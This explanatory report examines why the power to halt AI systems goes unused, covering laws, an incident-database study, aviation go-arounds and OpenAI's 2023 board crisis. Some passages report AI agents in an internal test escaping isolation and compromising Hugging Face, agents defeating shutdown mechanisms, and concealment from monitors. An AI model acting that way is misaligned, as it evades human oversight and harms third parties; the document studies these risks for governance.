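# Why the authority to shut down an AI system goes unused

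## What does it mean to stop an AI system, and who can do it?

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it does useful work. The small group of companies that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Many of their newer systems are agents, which are models that can use code, browsers and outside accounts to take actions as well as answer questions.

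A halt is any deliberate stop to an AI activity. Companies, their boards, their suppliers and governments all have some power to order one. The steps a halt requires and the losses it causes depend on how far the model has moved from development to customer use.

### What a halt interrupts

A developer can halt a training run, the process in which thousands of chips compute a model's weights over weeks or months. Engineers can usually save the partly trained model and resume training later. The company loses time and pays for idle chips, but people outside the company may not notice.

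A developer can also halt internal use. Developers use models for coding, experiments and safety tests well before releasing them, and things can already go wrong at that stage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes an internal test of cyber capabilities at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Halting internal use slows the company's own research but doesn't interrupt service to paying customers.

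The next point at which a company can stop is a planned release. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the US government's request. Such a delay postpones revenue and gives rivals time, but customers keep the models they already have.

Stopping an AI system can also mean withdrawing a service that customers already use. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to that model and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

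Of the four, withdrawal costs the most on the day it happens. Customers stop getting something they pay for, and some will have built their own products on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to dangerous behaviour in models already on the market, warn that users may come to depend on a new model's abilities, which makes it hard to restrict. They therefore propose a range of smaller measures short of full shutdown:

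- blocking particular users or groups;
- limiting how many outputs the model produces per hour;
- filtering outputs or removing a feature;
- prohibiting certain high-stakes uses.

A halt can be partial. In one scenario, a company cuts the hourly usage limit for everyone except customers it has cleared in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms, because a sudden stop there could itself do harm. Smaller measures like this are less disruptive and make it easier to act on a suspicion.

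A company loses less by halting an AI system early, but early halts become less useful over time. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish between the abilities to restrict training, inference (running a finished model to produce outputs) and post-training (further training that adapts the model). They point out that if a dangerous model already exists, restricting training matters less and governance has to concentrate on inference. A company that has not halted by then is left with the kind of halt that causes it the greatest losses.

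### Means, authority and decision

Stopping an AI system involves the technical means to stop it, the authority to order the stop, and the decision to use that authority. The phrase "kill switch" is misleading because it makes these sound like a single object.

Stopping an AI system means physically ending its activity, for example by cutting off users, revoking an agent's passwords and permissions, or turning off chips. These methods are sometimes inadequate. In June 2026, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from everybody but not from foreign nationals alone. Perez stresses that a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat it, a difficulty that older machines do not pose.

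Stop authority is the recognised right, under law, contract or company rules, to order a halt. It can be missing even when the means to stop a system exist. American courts used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Ending its use required no new technology, but according to Perez, no institution was set up to review, suspend or withdraw it.

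People can have both the means and the authority to stop a machine and still not decide to stop it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked, working stop button that anyone present was allowed to press. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to help, but nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

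In many of the roughly 1,400 recorded AI incidents that Perez examined, a stop was available and nobody used it. Engineers have written a great deal about off-switches, and legislators have begun to write about who has the authority to use them. Neither group explains why someone with both the switch and the authority would decide to leave a dangerous system running.

### Who holds some power to stop

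Several parties could halt a frontier developer's work, and their reach differs a good deal.

- Executives can order any of the four halts. The engineers who control the systems work for them, so an order from the top needs no one else's consent.
- The board of directors can instruct the executives or replace them. In principle it reaches everything the company does, but it has to act through staff who carry out its orders.
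- A safety committee reaches as far as its charter allows. At OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release.
- The cloud host, which rents out the data centres, can cut off the chips, and that ends training and customer service alike. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to control at the level of the data centre. Controls built into the chips themselves they rate as lacking even working prototypes.
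- A business customer can switch off the product it has built on a model. The model runs on for everyone else.
- A court can order a company to stop or change a system, but only once somebody brings a case. In 2020 an Italian court held that the delivery firm Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking riders was discriminatory and had to change.
- A regulator or ministry can order what a statute lets it order. Where no statute fits, officials may borrow one, as the Commerce Department did with export-control law in June 2026.

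All of this applies only if the developer still controls the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

A halt by one party does not necessarily end the activity. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which only OpenAI could turn off.

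### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 with duties that phase in over several years, contains the best-known stop provision. Article 14(4)(e) applies to high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or critical infrastructure. The supplier must build such a system so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. Article 26(5) also requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk.

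So a hospital or an employer can stop the system with a button, and sometimes must stop it. But Perez finds that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence it requires, and when the system may restart. No public authority may press the button. Regulators can act only on a system's presence on the market, by having it restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The general-purpose models underneath these products come under Article 93(1)(c), which lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also promise to hold back or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are not acceptable, but each signatory judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

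California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping both a model's training and every running copy under the developer's control. It left each developer to describe in its own safety plan when it would carry out a shutdown. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

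The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed American text so far. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would apply to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

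Those companies would have to maintain the technical capability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The bill counts four things as covered incidents:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
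- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

After determining that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself. The department would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

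The bill requires a company to keep a shutdown switch but never requires the company to use it on its own initiative. A developer with strong evidence of danger could keep its system running without violating the bill, as long as it had received no federal order to stop and reported any covered incident on time. The emergency power also applies only after an incident occurs. The bill mentions evidence of a "credible risk" only as a basis for the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take.

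The bill may also not cover the July breach. Covered incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberate attack on a system to find its flaws), and the breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover such an incident. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that agents loose on the open internet were no longer part of the test. The revenue condition is a harder obstacle to coverage, because an unreleased model has no customers.

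Critics doubt the order power for other reasons. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the federal requirement and do nothing more. His point about speed is a strong argument against relying on government orders alone, but a weaker one against the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which a company could use without waiting for an order.

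The bill is not law. On November 26, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January.

### Four questions for any stop rule

Perez considers rules like these complete only if they settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

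The Fable 5 episode shows what happens without such a rule. Anthropic could cut access, which answered part of the first question, but the others were disputed. The government based its case on a demonstrated way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The underlying disagreement was over who should make the final decision on whether the model was safe.

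Put to the three texts, the questions get these answers:

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | A system in use | Training, and copies the developer controls | Large commercial systems offered to others |
| Who may stop it? | The deployer and its human overseer | The developer | The developer, or Homeland Security by order |
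| On what evidence? | "Reason to consider" a risk, for the deployer's duty | Conditions the developer sets | For an order, a finding that an incident has occurred |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Left open | The developer's | For an order, the Secretary's, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, as well as from international bodies and companies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only the EU, one Korean act and Vietnam's AI law provide a way to stop a system in operation. Vietnam's law is the most complete. After a serious incident, it requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system, and it allows state agencies to require a suspension or recall.

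American law has no counterpart. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither authorizes anyone to interrupt the model during or after one. The other possible source of authority is the developers' own safety frameworks, which are published rules stating which model capabilities require which safeguards. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include commitments to delay or withhold development or deployment, but Perez found none that provides for halting a model already running.

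## How often is an available stop left unused?

The closest thing to a count comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near harms run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. By his figures, people could have stopped the system in roughly 580 recorded incidents, but nobody did in about 59% of them. The figure is rough and doesn't show why people failed to act. Commercial aviation has better data, because airline rules require pilots to break off a bad landing approach and analysts can check from flight data whether they do. Pilots nearly always continue a bad approach and land.

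### The AI incident record

Perez copied the database in May 2026, when it held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Both models received the same summary and press reports for each incident, and neither had access to the other's answers. When their answers differed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered beforehand.

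The models first classified the incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 and left 1,213. They then recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. This uses a strict definition of a stop, which excludes apologies, later patches and withdrawals after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop. The definition is hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 counts as a stop, although one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

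The 972 incidents without a stop divide as follows:

- In 340 (35%), a stop was available and nobody used it. Someone could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power.
- In 632 (65%), a stop was possible but absent. In 506 of these the missing piece was legal or institutional authority to carry out a stop or compel one. In the other 126 it was technology that someone would first have had to build.

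No incident was coded as one in which a stop was impossible even in principle. Only two involved a system that resisted being stopped, the case that most worries AI safety researchers.

The remaining 241 incidents did end in a stop, and setting them beside the 340 gives the 59% above. Most of these stops came from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
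| The company or another private organisation withdrew or suspended it | 76 | 32% |
| A regulator or government ordered a stop | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. That case belongs in the first row. California suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, and that case belongs in the second row.

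Technical cutoffs, the closest match to the popular idea of a kill switch, are the rarest kind of stop in the table. One reason is that a cutoff needs a signal to trigger it. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, so the car had nothing to react to. Most of the database concerns deepfakes, defamation, biased scoring and misinformation, where a machine has even less to measure and someone has to judge that harm is happening. Another reason is that, as Perez notes, stops that quietly avert harm are less likely to reach the database, which probably affects automatic cutoffs more than court orders. The 13% is therefore poor evidence that built-in switches don't work.

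### How far to trust the counts

The estimate that 80% of incidents were without a stop is fairly reliable. The share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, with no later intervention. The figure of 340 unused stops is much less reliable because it depends on judging what could have happened.

On that question the models agreed in only 60% of incidents. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so researchers often use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

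kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here the models scored 0.32, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That score implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 41% of incidents. Perez points out that kappa looks harsh when most cases fall into one category. That is a fair defence of the scores on whether a stop occurred, where four in five incidents have the same answer, but it helps less with feasibility, where the largest category holds only about half.

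Much of the disagreement was over cases where a company could switch off its own product, but no law required it to and no authority could force it. One coder may call the stop available because the company had the switch, while another may call it absent because nobody could compel its use. The models split this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, so the figure of 340 may be too high by his definition.

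The figure may also be too low for the question of why people leave their own powers unused. A company that can lawfully switch off its own product has stop authority whether or not a regulator can compel it to. Some of the 506 incidents with a legal gap may be of this kind, because a legal gap means only that nobody could make the operator stop, not that the operator was unable to.

The count of 506 also depends heavily on a coding rule. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Claude cited this coding rule in 331 of the 506 cases. A reader who thinks the main thing missing is a reliable filter would classify many of those cases as technical gaps instead.

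The balance is different for systems that act over several steps with little supervision, which are the closest to frontier developers' newest products. Among these, the technology to stop the system was missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in five. But most of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so the record contains little evidence about the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face.

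Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. He had picked harder, higher-stakes cases, so that error rate can't be applied to the whole database. The five changes do show that two models can make the same mistake independently.

A larger problem is that the database holds only reported harms and near harms. It misses many successful stops, which makes non-use look more common than it is. It also misses the occasions when someone ignored a danger and nothing happened, and this makes non-use look rarer. Nobody knows which effect is larger. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a similar collection of failures by AI agents, lists prevalence estimates and causal claims about controls among the uses its records do not support. The same caution applies here, because the 59% describes only recorded incidents and is not a rate for AI systems in general.

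"Available but unused" means only that somebody could have acted. That person may not have known about the harm, or may have thought it minor. They may have feared the consequences of stopping, or assumed that someone else would step in, as studies of bystanders would suggest. One of Perez's four questions for a stop rule is what evidence people had, but his coding does not record this for unused stops.

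### A stop that pilots are required to use

Aviation provides some of the evidence that the incident record lacks. An airliner coming in to land must be stable by a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet above the ground. Stable means that its speed, path, rate of descent and engine power are right and its wheels and flaps are in position. If it isn't stable by then, the crew must discontinue the approach, according to *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, published by the airlines' trade association, IATA. They do this with a go-around, in which they add power, climb away and usually try again.

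The rule names the trigger, an unstable approach, and the action, a go-around, which means breaking off the landing. The pilots who must act are at the controls. An AI company's safety framework rarely comes close to that. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, which promotes safer flying, cites Airbus and US regulator studies in which only 2 to 3% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the final report of a large study for the foundation, gives about 3%. Out of 1,000 approaches, around 40 would be unstable, and crews would break off about one of those and land from the other 39.

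That 3% comes from earlier data, including a 2011 review, not from the project's own survey. It also depends on what counts as unstable. Most airline policies require a go-around when a single measure is out of limits, while one US monitoring programme counts an approach as unstable only when more than two are. EASA's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a European data-sharing programme, requires three separate deviations above 500 feet but only one below. A definition that requires fewer deviations includes more mild cases, which crews have less reason to break off.

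The newest evidence is the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing*, a safety notice issued in August 2026. It reports that more unstable approaches are ending in a landing, but doesn't give a new rate. In its data for 2024 and 2025, continuing an unstable approach made an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. These events were mostly hard landings, landings too far along the runway, and tail strikes, and less often aircraft running off the runway.

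Still, landing from an unstable approach is not always a mistake. Go-arounds also carry risks, and crews report that about one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis accept that existing criteria may call for go-arounds when the danger is very low. The Civil Aviation Authority leaves the final decision with the captain, who may continue if a specific hazard makes the go-around riskier than landing. So the 97% includes some reasonable decisions that broke the written rule, as well as missed halts. But the missed halts are serious, since a foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway, concluded that a go-around would have prevented 83% of them.

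### Why pilots carry on

To find out what drives the decision, the project's researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots anonymously online. Each pilot described their most recent relevant approach in detail. If a pilot had both flown a go-around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, the researchers randomly assigned which one to recall. Comparing the two sets of answers from these pilots helps separate the effect of the situation from the effect of a pilot's caution or boldness.

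The pilots rated how strongly various things had influenced them on a four-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more influence:

| Influence on the decision | Recalling a go-around | Recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Instability of the aircraft | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Experience | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| Competence of the crew | 2.09 | 2.18 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession to land | 1.55 | 1.81 |
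| Reluctance to deal with the demands of a go-around | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Commercial pressure, such as schedules and connections | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Pressure from the company to land | 1.27 | 1.25 |

Company pressure scored low and made no measurable difference. Commercial and peer pressure were somewhat stronger among pilots recalling a landing, but the gaps were small. The two groups differed much more in how dangerous the situation seemed to them. Pilots rated on a six-point scale whether the instability was risky or unmanageable, and those recalling a go-around averaged 4.20, compared with 2.36 for those recalling a landing.

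Fear of punishment for stopping does not explain much either. Only 4% of the pilots recalling a landing said their company reprimanded people for go-arounds, and most expected the company to support one. Fewer than half said their company reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach. The lack of a penalty for continuing is also an incentive, but a much weaker one than a threat to someone's job.

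Conversation in the cockpit also mattered. In the survey, 56% of pilots describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those describing an unstable landing. Many pilots who landed later thought they had chosen wrongly, so it is hard to see their decision as a considered judgement that the rule did not apply.

These answers may be unreliable because pilots were explaining their own past behaviour. A pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it looked at the time. Pilots may also prefer to say they relied on their experience than to admit they were thinking about arriving late. The random assignment does not correct either problem.

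Repeated success is another explanation. Most unstable approaches end without incident, and the Civil Aviation Authority warns that crews and airlines can take each safe landing as proof that the margin was adequate. Blajev and Curtis call this "normalization of deviance", meaning that people break a rule so often without harm that breaking it becomes normal. Managers may do little to interrupt the habit. Only 19% of the people who opened a parallel survey for airline managers completed it, compared with 34% for the longer pilot survey, and the researchers took this as a first sign of disengagement.

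The comparison with AI is limited because the financial stakes differ. A go-around usually takes a little fuel and a few minutes, while withdrawing a leading model can lose a company customers and revenue, so money may well influence an AI executive more than a pilot. But pilots are aboard the aircraft, which gives them a strong personal reason to abandon a dangerous approach, and they still rarely do. Incentives are therefore one of several explanations for unused stops, and reducing the financial loss from a halt would not be enough if the people in charge did not see the danger or had grown used to it.

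Most operators that tracked compliance told the project's researchers off the record that their crews went around only 3 to 5% of the times the rule required it. A couple of airlines said their crews did so almost every time, so the low rate is not a fixed feature of flying.

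## What did the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 show about formal authority?

Unlike a pilot, who flies a go-around personally after deciding on it, a company's directors rely on other people to carry out their decisions, and those people may refuse. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were off the board.

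OpenAI's board didn't order anyone to stop training or withdraw a model when it dismissed the chief executive, but the dismissal is relevant to shutdown authority because it is the strongest thing a board can do when managers won't follow its instructions. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written soon after the events, compares the dismissal to pushing a red emergency button, which the board then "unpushed" under pressure.

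Most of the detail became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The people involved had to testify under oath and hand over private messages. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member advisory jury found on May 18, 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware reported in *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not decide whether Altman and his colleagues had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission. Musk said he would appeal.

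The result is a large body of sworn evidence about the crisis, but no verdict on who was right. Some of the evidence is one-sided. GeekWire, a technology news site whose reporter went through more than 200 of the documents, warns that Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support his case. Some witnesses also have a financial interest. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, owns a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

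### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take money from investors and capped their returns. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work better than people, benefits humanity. They had no duty to make investors a profit. Executives ran the company from day to day, and the board controlled them mainly through its power to replace the chief executive.

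Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. According to GeekWire, an internal OpenAI memo from 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed Microsoft's approval, including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire's examples do not include choosing the chief executive. The directors did not consult Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, before the dismissal. Courthouse News reports that he testified that a director should have contacted him first.

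Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology turned out to matter more than a vote. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers wrote that by 2023 Microsoft held rights to all the technology OpenAI had developed or would develop during the two companies' agreement, except AGI. Microsoft also ran its own service based on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

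Employees had no vote either, though many owned shares. OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy shares from staff in a tender offer that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion. Senior employees expected to receive millions of dollars each.

### Why the directors acted in secret

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition of October 1, 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said the idea had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, leaving six. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held two of the seats. The other four directors were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority of six is four, so dismissing Altman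 required all four of their votes.

These directors had reason to think they could lose their seats if they pressed Altman. Toner testified, in extracts that Heath published, that in April 2023 Altman proposed removing D'Angelo, citing a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold access to models from several AI companies. The board had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only when a director was closely involved with a company training competing frontier models, and Quora trained none. Brockman then offered a different reason for removing him. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to oversee the company more actively. She also said that Altman had contributed to a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert to the board.

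The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, and Sutskever repeated her accounts of other people's experiences without checking them. He suggested several people the directors might speak to, but he did not speak to them himself and could not recall any discussion with the other directors about speaking to them. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. Murati did support the central complaint under oath, testifying that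 Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

McCauley confirmed in her own testimony that six things had contributed to the decision:

- Altman had been slow to add an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the directors that a safety board, which reviewed new releases, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. They came to believe this was untrue.
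- He had not told them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without such a review.
- He had not told them about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022. Toner and McCauley found out from Twitter.
- He had, in McCauley's view, falsely claimed that she wanted Toner to leave the board.
- He had, again in her view, falsely claimed that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model.

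Altman denies that he was dishonest. He told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He described the ChatGPT release as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release itself.

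### The five days

On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. The next day, she called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon. The directors immediately published a short announcement, in which the only reason they gave was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. By that night, Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned.

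Nadella was texting Altman by Saturday morning. That evening Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, reported that his staff had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund it and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Microsoft calculated that it would cost roughly $25 billion to take on OpenAI's team, match their pay and replace the shares they would give up.

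The directors briefly had another option. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board that weekend about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and have Anthropic take over the leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead Anthropic. As he remembered it, Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive.

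He did not know what the obstacles were, but Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, may have been one. If its approval rights from 2019 still applied, it could have blocked a merger. The board could remove Altman on its own authority, but it probably needed Microsoft's consent to hand OpenAI to another developer.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that when Altman texted Murati during the crisis to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she told him they were very bad and called his coming replacement "rando Twitch guy". Nadella announced on Sunday night that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

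On Monday, employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. The planned share sale was in doubt too, since few people expected investors to buy shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company without Altman or most of its staff.

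By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the next board. Altman discussed candidates by text with the Microsoft executives Nadella, Scott and Smith. Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about one candidate. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. WIRED reports that they vetoed at least two, though Nadella described Microsoft's contributions as suggestions.

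Altman eventually proposed a board of three. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join D'Angelo, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Smith thought it was too risky to leave Altman's future to Summers. Altman also disliked the arrangement but said he would accept it to save the company. OpenAI announced his return that night.

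### Why the board could not hold its position

The board's dismissal of Altman took effect immediately, and two other people held his post after him. No court or shareholder overturned the decision. OpenAI reversed it because its employees were prepared to leave and do their work elsewhere.

An AI developer can replace one researcher who resigns, but not 700 employees in a week, and without them it can't train models or keep its services running for long. Threats of mass resignation are usually hard to carry out, since everyone who leaves needs a new job and most would give up unvested shares. AI researchers also need enormous numbers of chips. Microsoft could provide the jobs and the chips, already had rights to OpenAI's technology, and was willing to compensate people for their lost shares. OpenAI's staff could therefore make a believable threat to leave, and they would lose little by carrying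 it out.

The directors could therefore bring Altman back or keep him out and oversee a nearly empty company. Keeping him out would not have stopped the work, because much the same team would have continued it at Microsoft, under executives with no duty to the nonprofit's mission.

The directors and executives argued about whether destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. When asked whether he agreed, Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, but at that point it was "definitely" no.

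Toner's position has some logic. A nonprofit that exists to make AI safe and beneficial might rather close its company than let it do serious harm, and directors who will never accept closure cannot resist a threat of mass resignation. But Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and closing the company would have done little for safety if those employees rebuilt it at Microsoft within weeks.

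Each employee's choice also depended on what the others were likely to do. In a bank run, even customers who trust the bank withdraw their money when they see everyone else doing so, because those who wait may get nothing. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who had no objection to working for Shear still had little reason to stay if all the others were leaving. Employees gave up much less by signing the letter than by resigning, and every signature made a mass departure look more likely to those who had not yet signed.

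Employees who can leave together have a check on the board that is not written into any corporate charter. This check depends on several conditions, all of which held at OpenAI in 2023. The employees were hard to replace, they could organise within days, one company could hire them all, and most of the directors wanted OpenAI to survive. A board would have a better chance of enforcing a halt if staff were divided, or if no rival had the money and chips to hire them. Employees could also use this power to push for a halt, by threatening to leave unless the company stopped developing a model they believed was dangerous.

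### What moved the staff

Employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Divided equally among 770 people, Microsoft's $25 billion would be about $32 million each, although actual holdings were surely very unequal. The tender offer would have let some employees sell shares for cash soon.

At first, employees who wanted to protect their shares needed OpenAI to recover. After Microsoft promised to match their holdings, they could hope to keep their wealth by working under Altman again at OpenAI or by following him to Microsoft, but staying under the existing board would put it at risk.

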